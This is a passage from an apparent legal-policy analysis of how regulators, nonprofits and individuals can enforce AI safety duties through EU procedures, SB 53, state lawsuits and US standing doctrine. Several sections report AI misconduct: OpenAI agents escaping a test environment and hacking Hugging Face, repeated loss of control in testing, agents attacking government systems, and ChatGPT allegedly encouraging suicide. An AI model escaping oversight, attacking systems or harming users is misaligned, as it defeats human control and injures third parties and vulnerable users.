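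These rights have limits. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach does not have to impose a fine if it does not consider one necessary. National law still determines how far a complainant can take part in the case, although a 2025 regulation will let complainants in cross-border cases comment before an authority rejects their complaint.

The GDPR's complaint system would also be hard to copy for AI safety, because its complaint rights depend on a particular person being involved. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. Holmen had standing because the false story was about him, whereas a developer's failure to test for loss of control does not concern anyone in particular.

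### When the Commission does nothing

The same difficulty arises in the EU's own courts. Suppose a watchdog sends the AI Office solid evidence of a breach and hears nothing. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets people sue an EU institution for failing to act, but they must first call on it to act and then wait two months.

A private claimant has to show that the institution failed to take a decision addressed to the claimant, or one that would concern it "directly and individually". An order to fix or withdraw a model would be addressed to the developer, so the watchdog would have to rely on individual concern, which has a notoriously strict test.

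The test for standing comes from a 1963 case in which Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged a Commission decision that stopped Germany from lowering the import duty on them. The Court of Justice held that the decision affected Plaumann only as an importer of clementines, a business anybody could take up at any time. To have standing, a claimant must have some attribute, or be in some situation, that distinguishes it from everyone else.

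Public interest groups rarely pass this test. In 1998 the court turned away Greenpeace and local residents who objected to EU funding for two power stations in the Canary Islands. In 2021 it turned away families and a Sámi youth association who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. This is perverse for AI safety, because each person's chance of being able to sue over a danger falls as the number of people it threatens rises.

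A claimant with standing would still face other obstacles. The AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" use its powers over model providers, and it is hard to prove that failing to use an optional power is unlawful. The Commission can also end a case about inaction by stating its position, even if that position is a refusal to act. The claimant would then have to challenge the refusal and would face the test for standing again.

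In competition law, a business or person with a legitimate interest can file a formal complaint with the Commission, comment before the Commission rejects it, and challenge the rejection in court. The AI Act's drafters could have given critics a similar procedure for general-purpose models but did not.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, is more accessible. Any EU resident, or any organisation with its registered office in the EU, can complain even if the problem did not harm them. If the AI Office ignored a watchdog's letters, the Ombudsman could ask why and publish a criticism. But the Ombudsman cannot order an investigation of the developer, and a small American group would need a European partner to file the complaint.

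The Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations, mostly consumer groups, go to a national court without going through the regulator. They can ask the court to stop a company from breaching certain EU laws or to make it compensate consumers. Article 110 of the AI Act added the AI Act to those laws, and noyb has had the necessary approval since 2024. But the breach must harm, or be likely to harm, consumers' collective interests, and an organisation that wants to sue in another member state needs a record of protecting consumers. A group that monitors only frontier AI safety might not qualify.

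A developer would also object that national courts cannot hear such a case. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If judges read that power as covering lawsuits too, the directive would help consumers in cases about chatbots and deepfakes, but not in cases about the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk.

### The AI Office's first information requests

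The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models three weeks after gaining its powers, without waiting for complaints. On 26 August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, wrote that requests had already gone to more than 30 companies. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, dates the first requests to 29 August, but these reports show that they were sent earlier.

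The right date for the AI Office's first requests for information is 24 August. Mätzler, who represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that she wrote about the requests over the following weekend, which began on Saturday 29 August.

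The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. According to Euractiv, it also asked how much access developers give to external evaluators and how they take account of safety recommendations from outside. The British parliamentarians asked Google similar questions in 2025, but a company that persistently ignores the Commission risks a fine.

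Virkkunen did not name the companies that received requests for information. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Brussels had sought information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission sent no request to some leading developers because it was already in close contact with them. It calls these private talks, or "technical compliance dialogues", its "first tool of choice", and may use formal powers if the talks are not enough.

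Talks between the AI Office and a developer can fix a problem faster than a legal case, and staff may speak more openly in them. But they leave no public record, so if the AI Office persuaded a developer to run a missing test, the critic who had spotted the gap might never find out. The information requests come before any formal investigation, and the Commission has not said that a complaint prompted them.

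### California's Attorney General

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

The enforcement clause does not explain how to count violations. If a developer ran a model without a required safeguard for three months, a court might count one violation or dozens. The clause also provides only monetary remedies, so a judge who found a breach would need another legal basis to order the company to install the safeguard.

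Anyone can write to the Attorney General about a suspected breach. He does not have to investigate, and California courts do not normally order a prosecutor to bring a case. He also does not have to reply or explain, which is why The Midas Project could not learn whether its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex had led to an investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons to stay silent, since speaking could warn a company about what they know or damage one that has done nothing wrong. But their silence means a critic cannot tell whether a complaint is under review or unopened.

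New York and Illinois have the same arrangement, but critics may fare slightly better there. New York's new office might be able to use its rule-making power to set up a proper complaint procedure. In Illinois, once the yearly audits begin, a watchdog could send the Attorney General an auditor's finding instead of its own reading of a company document.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The first big case against a frontier developer in California began with an incident that OpenAI itself disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this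 incident since the start".

At the end of September, Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents at OpenAI and invites anyone with information to come forward. It does not mention a complaint from a watchdog. The hack had made news around the world, and there is no sign that Bonta needed a critic to point it out.

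CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was also examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and that 15 states led by Iowa had asked OpenAI about the hack.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that outside critics could not have produced from published documents.

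The state makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a community. Neither claim is under SB 53's own penalty clause, which fits The Next Web's earlier assessment that the hack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

The older laws also offer more remedies. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation, but the state is also asking for court orders and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, Bonta wants a judge to make the company change how it works, and he calls its public promises about safety deceptive. If that argument succeeds,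 a voluntary commitment could have legal consequences in California without any AI safety statute, because a company that advertises a precaution it does not take may be misleading the public.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on its agents, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

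The case is encouraging for outside critics because it shows that a state will take on one of its most valuable companies over safety. But Bonta acted after a real attack on a named victim. The allegations that critics have brought under SB 53 are about missing safeguards and paperwork that have not yet led to visible harm, and a prosecutor with limited staff can most easily decline to pursue breaches of this kind.

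### The petition over OpenAI's charitable assets

Critics may have had more influence in an earlier dispute unrelated to SB 53. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's Attorney General supervises charities to ensure they use their assets for their stated purpose. When OpenAI planned to restructure its business, it needed to satisfy him and Delaware's Attorney General, because it is incorporated in Delaware.

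In April 2025 more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to investigate the plan and protect the charity's assets. They feared that OpenAI would move wealth and control from the nonprofit to investors. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, and said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

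The petitioners could reasonably take some credit, but the Attorney General's office had asked OpenAI about its plans before their petition arrived. Other opponents, including former employees and Elon Musk, were making the same argument.

In October 2025 Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and did not oppose its restructuring. OpenAI agreed that a safety and security committee would review its models and could stop a release. It also agreed that, on safety and security questions, the directors of its business arm must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. SB 53 contains no requirement as strong as either promise.

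Bonta could ask for so much because OpenAI wanted something from him. Under SB 53, a developer does not need the Attorney General's approval to release a model, so he has no similar chance to bargain, and critics have no approval decision to influence.

The April petitioners did not become parties to the memorandum. If they came to believe OpenAI was ignoring its safety committee, they would have to take their evidence back to the Attorney General and ask him to act.

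## Suing an AI company

Critics who cannot get a regulator to act can try suing the company themselves. In the United States, a judge will look at their evidence only if they have a cause of action, meaning a law that lets private parties sue over this kind of wrong, and standing to bring the particular case. SB 53 gives critics no cause of action, so those who have sued have relied on older laws about dangerous products, public nuisance and unfair business practices. Their chances depend heavily on whether they sue in federal or state court.

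### Hunt v. OpenAI

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. He had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety. He wanted the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted proper safety measures, many of them OpenAI's own. Hunt's Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, lists among them an abandoned promise to spend 20% of the company's resources on alignment and safety research. He was in effect asking the court to enforce voluntary commitments. No law did that directly, so he pleaded public nuisance, defective and negligent design, failure to warn, and a Hawaiian doctrine that obliges the state to protect natural resources.

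Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September 2025 for lack of standing, without considering whether OpenAI's products were safe. Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as a three-part test for standing. The claimant must have an injury in fact, meaning a concrete and personal harm that has happened or is about to happen. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury (causation), and a ruling for the claimant must be likely to remedy it (redressability).

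Hunt's complaint failed because the injuries it alleged were too uncertain. He had written that professional jobs "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and Otake quoted eight such passages, emphasising the tentative wording in each. She held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", a phrase from *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared the government was listening to their calls could not sue.

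A claimant today could write a stronger complaint than Hunt's. He sued before any OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, as happened in July 2026. But that evidence would only help show that harm is close. Hunt also had to show that the harm would affect him in a "personal and individual way", and the dangers he described threatened everyone in Hawaii. Critics fail the EU's test of individual concern for much the same reason.

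He answered that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart from other residents, and argued that Hawaii's Supreme Court accepts such involvement as a basis for standing. Otake replied that the federal test is stricter, and cited two precedents that leave AI safety experts little basis for standing.

In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court held that an environmental group's long-standing concern and expertise did not entitle it to challenge a ski resort that Disney planned in a California valley. The club then amended its complaint to say that its members used the valley, and the case went on. A group critical of frontier AI has no obvious equivalent, since a loss of control over AI would threaten its members no more than anyone else. *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988) is an even closer precedent. Johnson, a computer professional, feared that automated warning systems could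 launch American nuclear missiles by mistake. The appeals court found his professional insight irrelevant because he had to show a personal stake.

Expertise helps someone testify about a danger but doesn't make them more likely to be harmed by it. Judges insist on this difference because, if concern and knowledge were enough to sue, any well-informed person could ask a court to settle a question that voters and legislators were still debating. Otake quoted a Californian judge who told plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting" when dismissing an earlier complaint about AI's risks to humanity in 2024.

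OpenAI also challenged the remedy, noting that Hunt had not alleged that it was the only company offering AI in Hawaii or that its rivals had adequate safeguards. If a judge barred ChatGPT from the state, people could use Gemini or Claude instead. Hunt pointed to OpenAI's dominant market position, but Otake agreed with the company that Hunt had not explained how the order would fix the problems he described.

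This objection depends on how broadly a claimant describes the harm. An order against OpenAI would help someone whose medical records ChatGPT was about to leak. It would do much less for someone worried about advanced AI in general, as long as other companies were free to build it. A claimant could sue the leading developers together, but would have to leave out some foreign ones that an American court could not easily control.

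Otake allowed Hunt to amend every claim except the one about natural resources, because that doctrine binds only the state. He filed an amended complaint and asked again for an injunction, and on 9 October she ordered OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). A week later, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reported OpenAI's response that possible future harms are not injuries and that an order against one company would not cure them anyway. No later reports of the case have been published.

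The first dismissal rested only on standing, so OpenAI's other arguments are still undecided. OpenAI had argued that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president. It had also argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Both are likely to return in the larger cases other claimants have since brought.

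### What a statute could add

Hunt's best precedent was *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts had challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. American cars produced only a small part of the world's emissions, so the agency argued that regulating them would not save the state's coastline. The Supreme Court still found that the state had standing to sue. Hunt took this to mean that a court can act against one major contributor to a problem even if others keep contributing to it.

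Otake thought the case was easy to distinguish because Congress had authorised that type of challenge to the agency but had given Hunt no similar procedural right. The Supreme Court had said that someone with such a right "can assert that right without meeting all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy".

Her reasoning suggests that legislation could help critics. Congress could, for example, give the public a right to comment on a developer's safety framework before a federal agency approves it. A critic whom the agency ignored would then no longer have to prove that better procedure would have prevented a disaster, or that the disaster was close.

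A critic suing an AI company would still need something of their own at stake. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court confirmed that losing a procedural right is not an injury unless the loss affects some concrete interest. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state was already losing coastal land it owned to rising seas, and the Court gave weight to its being a state. Massachusetts was also suing a public agency that had refused to use its powers, which is quite different from suing a private company.

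The Supreme Court set a firmer limit in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer's credit check flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. He sued under a federal statute that requires credit agencies to take reasonable care to ensure accuracy and lets consumers sue if they don't.

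The Court held that 1,853 members of the group had standing because TransUnion had sent misleading reports about them to businesses, a harm that resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had the same kind of false alert in their files, and a jury had found the same breach of the same statute. But the majority wrote that under Article III "an injury in law is not an injury in fact", so these people could not sue over alerts that TransUnion had shown to no one.

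If Congress let anyone sue a developer that skipped a required safety test, most critics would be in the position of the 6,332. Even though the company had broken the law and the critics had a statutory right to sue, a federal judge would have to dismiss their case because the violation hadn't harmed them in particular.

Within that limit, a statute can supply the cause of action that Hunt had to improvise from nuisance and product law. It can let people sue over real harms that older law did not cover, provided those harms bear some resemblance to ones courts have traditionally recognised. It can also give the public a right to information, which is the most promising of the three for a watchdog.

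In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted membership and spending records that they believed campaign finance law required a lobbying organisation to publish. The Supreme Court held that lacking these records was a concrete injury, because the records would have helped the voters judge candidates. Public Citizen had won the same point in 1989, in a case about the committee of lawyers that advises on federal judges. The *TransUnion* majority left these decisions in place, but added that missing information must have some adverse effect on the person who lacks it.

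If a federal version of SB 53 included a right to sue, critics could use this opening. The Midas Project, for example, could not find a summary of OpenAI's loss-of-control assessment for GPT-6 Astra. If federal law entitled the public to that summary, the group could argue that it was unable to warn users or compare developers without it. The group would have a much weaker claim over the February dispute, in which OpenAI openly described what it had done and the disagreement was about whether it should have done more.

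| Claimant in federal court | Without a federal AI safety statute | If Congress let anyone sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who fears a catastrophe | No standing, as in *Hunt* | Still no standing |
| Watchdog that cannot get a safety assessment | No federal right to see it | Possible standing, if the law makes the assessment public and the watchdog can show how it suffers without it |
| Business whose servers a runaway model attacked | Standing under ordinary injury law | Standing, and perhaps a simpler claim if the breach led to the attack |

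Article III applies only to federal courts. Each state decides who may sue in its own courts, and some have much looser rules. Hunt may have done better to sue in state court, since his argument about expertise came from decisions of Hawaii's Supreme Court. OpenAI could have tried to move a state case to federal court, as companies often do when the claimant lives in another state. But a federal judge who finds no standing in a case moved this way must normally send it back, and the claimant can continue under the state's rules.

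### The nonprofits' case in San Francisco

Four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 12 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Suing all five weakens the objection that customers would switch to a rival.

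The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, which summarises an Al Jazeera report, the halt would last until the companies proved that the technology was under human control. The groups cite as evidence the companies' own warnings and attacks by AI agents on government websites and other systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly.

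The groups are suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which the Attorney General used against OpenAI four days later. They accuse the companies of business practices that create a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, adds that the practices allegedly endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. California's Civil Code has defined a nuisance in similar terms since the nineteenth century.

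A private claimant may have a tactical reason to base an unfair competition claim on public nuisance rather than sue over the nuisance directly. A direct suit would require the claimant to show a special injury, different in kind from what the public suffers, and that would bring back Hunt's difficulty. The Unfair Competition Law instead requires a loss of money or property.

Before 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the general public under California's unfair competition law, even if they had not been harmed. Some lawyers used the law to extract settlements from garages and nail salons over trivial breaches. Californian voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. Public prosecutors are exempt, so the Attorney General does not have to show that California lost anything.

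The nonprofits say they lost resources because they had to drop planned work to deal with threatened harms from AI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors how to respond. Lower courts had held that this time didn't count as a loss because the association was doing its normal work.

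The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an organisation has lost money or property if it spends resources responding to an unfair practice that threatens its mission. The mission must be genuine and predate the dispute, and the spending must be separate from the cost of suing. Staff time counts, because the organisation pays for it and could have used it for something else.

That decision puts the nonprofits in a much better position than Hunt was in. Public Citizen was protecting consumers for decades before chatbots existed, and it can probably show that it moved people from other projects to AI. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more difficulty, because it exists to campaign about AI and would have spent its money on AI anyway. But the medical association also existed to help doctors deal with insurers, and the court did not hold that against it. Each group will need records of what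 it spent and a plausible link between that spending and the particular companies.

The companies will probably cite a later federal case, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that groups of doctors opposed to abortion could not gain standing to sue by spending money on a campaign against a drug's approval. Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, so the companies could argue that California should now narrow its rule too. But California's Supreme Court has final authority over the meaning of Californian statutes, and a trial judge in San Francisco must follow *Aetna* until that court changes its rule.

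Getting an injunction may be harder than establishing standing. A judge can grant one under the Unfair Competition Law but may decline if it would mean doing a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court refused to determine whether a chain of nursing homes employed enough nurses, because a state department was better equipped to do it. Deciding which AI training runs are safe would be harder than deciding whether a nursing home has enough staff. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's founder told Al Jazeera that a pause would need a definition of the forbidden work, government inspections and a way to verify compliance. A trial judge has no inspectors. The group is also asking Congress to act.

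The nonprofits might do better with a more modest request, such as an order that the company publish a missing risk assessment. They would need a rule that requires publication, which a codified standard could provide. A judge who will not design AI policy may still be willing to check whether a company has complied with a statute.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Defendants in California usually have 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it in court, so their legal arguments should begin to appear in mid-December.

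### Whether critics can borrow SB 53

News reports describe the nonprofits' case as a nuisance case and do not mention SB 53. A future critic might combine SB 53 with California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful" business practice. California courts let claimants prove such a practice by showing a breach of nearly any other law, even one that private parties cannot enforce themselves. A group that had lost money because a developer ignored its own safety framework might then ask a judge to order the developer to follow it. SB 53's penalty clause does not give even the Attorney General that remedy.

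Under SB 53, a civil penalty can be recovered only in an action brought by the Attorney General. On one reading, the word "only" applies just to penalties, so a nonprofit may still seek an injunction under the older law.

Precedent favours this reading. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue shops for selling cigarettes to children, even though the claim rested on a criminal statute that the company had no power to enforce. The court went further in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), letting bank customers base a claim on a federal disclosure law after Congress had repealed their right to sue under it. The test is whether the other statute actually bars the claim, and a statute does not do so merely by leaving out a private right of action.

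SB 53 does not expressly bar people from using it as the basis for a private right of action under another law. California's legislature did write that bar into the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's data protection law, which suggests it would have done the same in SB 53 if it had wanted to. SB 53's closing provisions also suggest that such suits are not barred, since they make its duties cumulative with those in other laws and preserve existing remedies.

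On the other reading, the legislature put one official in charge and set a penalty cap that reflects severity, so it would make little sense to let any nonprofit that lost a few hours of staff time obtain an order more intrusive than a fine. Courts have sometimes stopped claimants from bypassing a statutory scheme this way. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court confirmed that policyholders may not base unfair competition claims on violations of the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act, because an earlier decision had left enforcement of that act to the insurance commissioner. In *Loeffler v. Target* (2014), it rejected a suit by shoppers who said Target had wrongly charged them sales tax on takeaway coffee, because tax law has its own procedure for such disputes.

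The first reading fits SB 53's wording better. Insurance and tax both have a specialised agency and a procedure that private lawsuits could disrupt, while SB 53 relies on a prosecutor with a general power to sue. But no court has decided this yet, and a judge wary of supervising AI developers might welcome a reason to refuse to allow such lawsuits.

A critic who sues over a breached safety standard would also have to prove that the breach caused them a loss. The Midas Project spent staff time checking whether OpenAI's releases included risk tiers, but it would probably have spent that time even if the tiers had been there. A hospital charity would have a stronger case if it relied on published assessments and paid for its own test when a required one was missing.

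People who have suffered harm can use a safety statute to help prove negligence. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a safety law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Lawyers have already used this doctrine against OpenAI in four of the eight ChatGPT lawsuits covered by a motion to group them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

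The victim of a runaway model could use a breach of SB 53 as evidence against the company. But the act is aimed at catastrophes, so the company could argue that the legislature did not intend to prevent smaller harms.

### Courts without a safety code

Nine other states have sued OpenAI without any statute like SB 53. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, when its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, filed a case in Highlands County against OpenAI and against its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The state had been reviewing conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* also lists claims of negligence,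 defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation.

Uthmeier treats OpenAI's safety assurances as advertising claims that a court can test. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* cites LinkedIn posts that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections". Uthmeier also expressly made no claims under federal law, a common way of keeping a case in state court. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back.

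On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary order that would go well beyond SB 53. The order would require OpenAI to have independent safeguards and third-party approval before developing any AI model, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He based the request on statements in which Altman and others called for government action, and wrote that they had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days earlier. It said it would resume once it had better safeguards and that it wanted rules for the whole industry.

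The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. Even if Uthmeier wins, the order may have limited reach. Tom's Hardware points out that the Florida statute provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", and that OpenAI could train its models elsewhere.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Most of their allegations are about self-harm, delusions and violence. But they also want the courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving AI without first making sure that it will act in line with human values.

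The eight states suing OpenAI rely mostly on general consumer and injury law. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* notes that Nebraska also invokes a law on the design of online services for children. OpenAI responded that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

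The states had taken the same approach to the Hugging Face hack. In August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC makes the general point in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law has an exemption for AI.

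Injured users have also been able to sue without a safety code. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants, several of them families of people who died, say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. Their injuries are not in doubt, although OpenAI can dispute that it caused them.

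These cases are of limited help to outside critics. Attorneys general can sue because their states authorise them to protect the public, and bereaved families can sue over their own losses. Outside critics usually have neither that authority nor a loss of their own.

General consumer law is also narrower than a safety code, because it mainly covers whether a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. A developer that never said anything about loss of control would be hard to sue for misleading people about it, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep quiet. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to that risk. A prosecutor could later test those statements under consumer law, as California is already trying to do with OpenAI's earlier promises.

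### How a safety code can close courts

A safety code can also take away lawsuits that critics or victims could otherwise bring. The mildest way is to let only the government enforce the code. If judges adopt the narrow reading of SB 53, critics may not use its new duties to support claims under other laws, but they keep the claims they had before, including nuisance. A bar as broad as the one in California's privacy law would leave no doubt that critics can't use the duties this way.

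Congress can block more kinds of lawsuits than a state legislature can. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states and other claimants sued five power companies over greenhouse gas emissions under nuisance law developed by federal judges. The Supreme Court rejected these claims because the Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency power over those emissions. The agency had not yet limited emissions from existing power plants, but the Court considered its authority to do so enough. A federal AI safety statute could likewise block federal nuisance claims years before any regulator used its new powers.

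State-law claims are harder to eliminate because Congress has to preempt them, either expressly or by passing a law that conflicts with them. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. A federal statute forbade states to add their own "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court counted the ordinary duty of care as a requirement. The Riegels lost their claims without a trial on whether the catheter was defective.

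A federal AI law with similar wording could defeat many of the claims that Florida and the other states have brought. It might also leave the public worse off than Riegel was, because the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed his catheter before doctors used it, while frontier models don't need approval from any American agency. A clause that preserved general consumer and injury law would avoid most of these problems. The nonprofits suing in San Francisco want Congress to go further and let states adopt stricter AI rules than the federal minimum.

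No federal statute had displaced the state AI safety laws by early December 2026. The president's executive order against them cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would displace those laws only if Congress passed it.

In November 2025, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress to reject a ban on state AI laws (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). Democrats who want tighter rules take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a ban with no federal safety rules attached less likely. But to pass such rules, they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and companies may offer to support a federal safety law in exchange for broad preemption of state law. That deal could give critics a national safety code but take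 away their ability to sue in state court.

A company can also use compliance as a defence. In most American injury cases, obeying a safety statute is evidence that a defendant was careful, but a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. Judges sometimes let the statute settle the question. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a boy became severely ill after his mother gave him aspirin. The warning label was in English, and she read only Spanish. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn in Spanish because regulators required only English.

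Legislators can write the defence into law. A 2018 Ohio statute protects a business from certain lawsuits over data breaches if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. A similar statute for AI would give developers a strong incentive to adopt a safety framework. But if it let each company decide what its framework contains, as SB 53 does, a victim's case could depend on a document the developer wrote for itself.

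SB 53 contains no such defence. California's courts also shield conduct from an unfair competition claim only if the legislature has permitted it, and it is not enough that the legislature has not forbidden it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework before releasing a model, but this does not permit the developer to release a dangerous one.

The five companies in San Francisco can still make a weaker version of the argument. A judge has discretion over whether to grant an injunction, and may be reluctant to halt development when California's elected officials considered the same danger and chose to ask for reports.

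## International complaint procedures against states and companies

Hunt and the four nonprofits could at least go to an independent court. Someone who accuses a government of breaking its promises may face judges appointed by that government, or find that no domestic law covers the case. Since 1945, states have set up several dozen international bodies that receive such complaints. Some accept complaints only from states, some also accept them from private people, and one network takes complaints against companies. Few can enforce their decisions, so their experience helps show how useful access is to a critic when the sanction is weak.

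### States as gatekeepers

In *Legalized Dispute Resolution* (2000), Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter, three of the scholars who defined legalization, compared international courts on independence, access and embeddedness. They asked what difference it makes who can bring a case.

Independence is how freely judges can decide against governments. It depends on who picks the judges, how long they serve, how broad their mandate is, and whether they have the money and staff to establish facts for themselves. Access is how easily anyone other than a state can bring a case before the court. Embeddedness is how far a ruling takes effect without the losing government acting, usually because that country's courts apply it.

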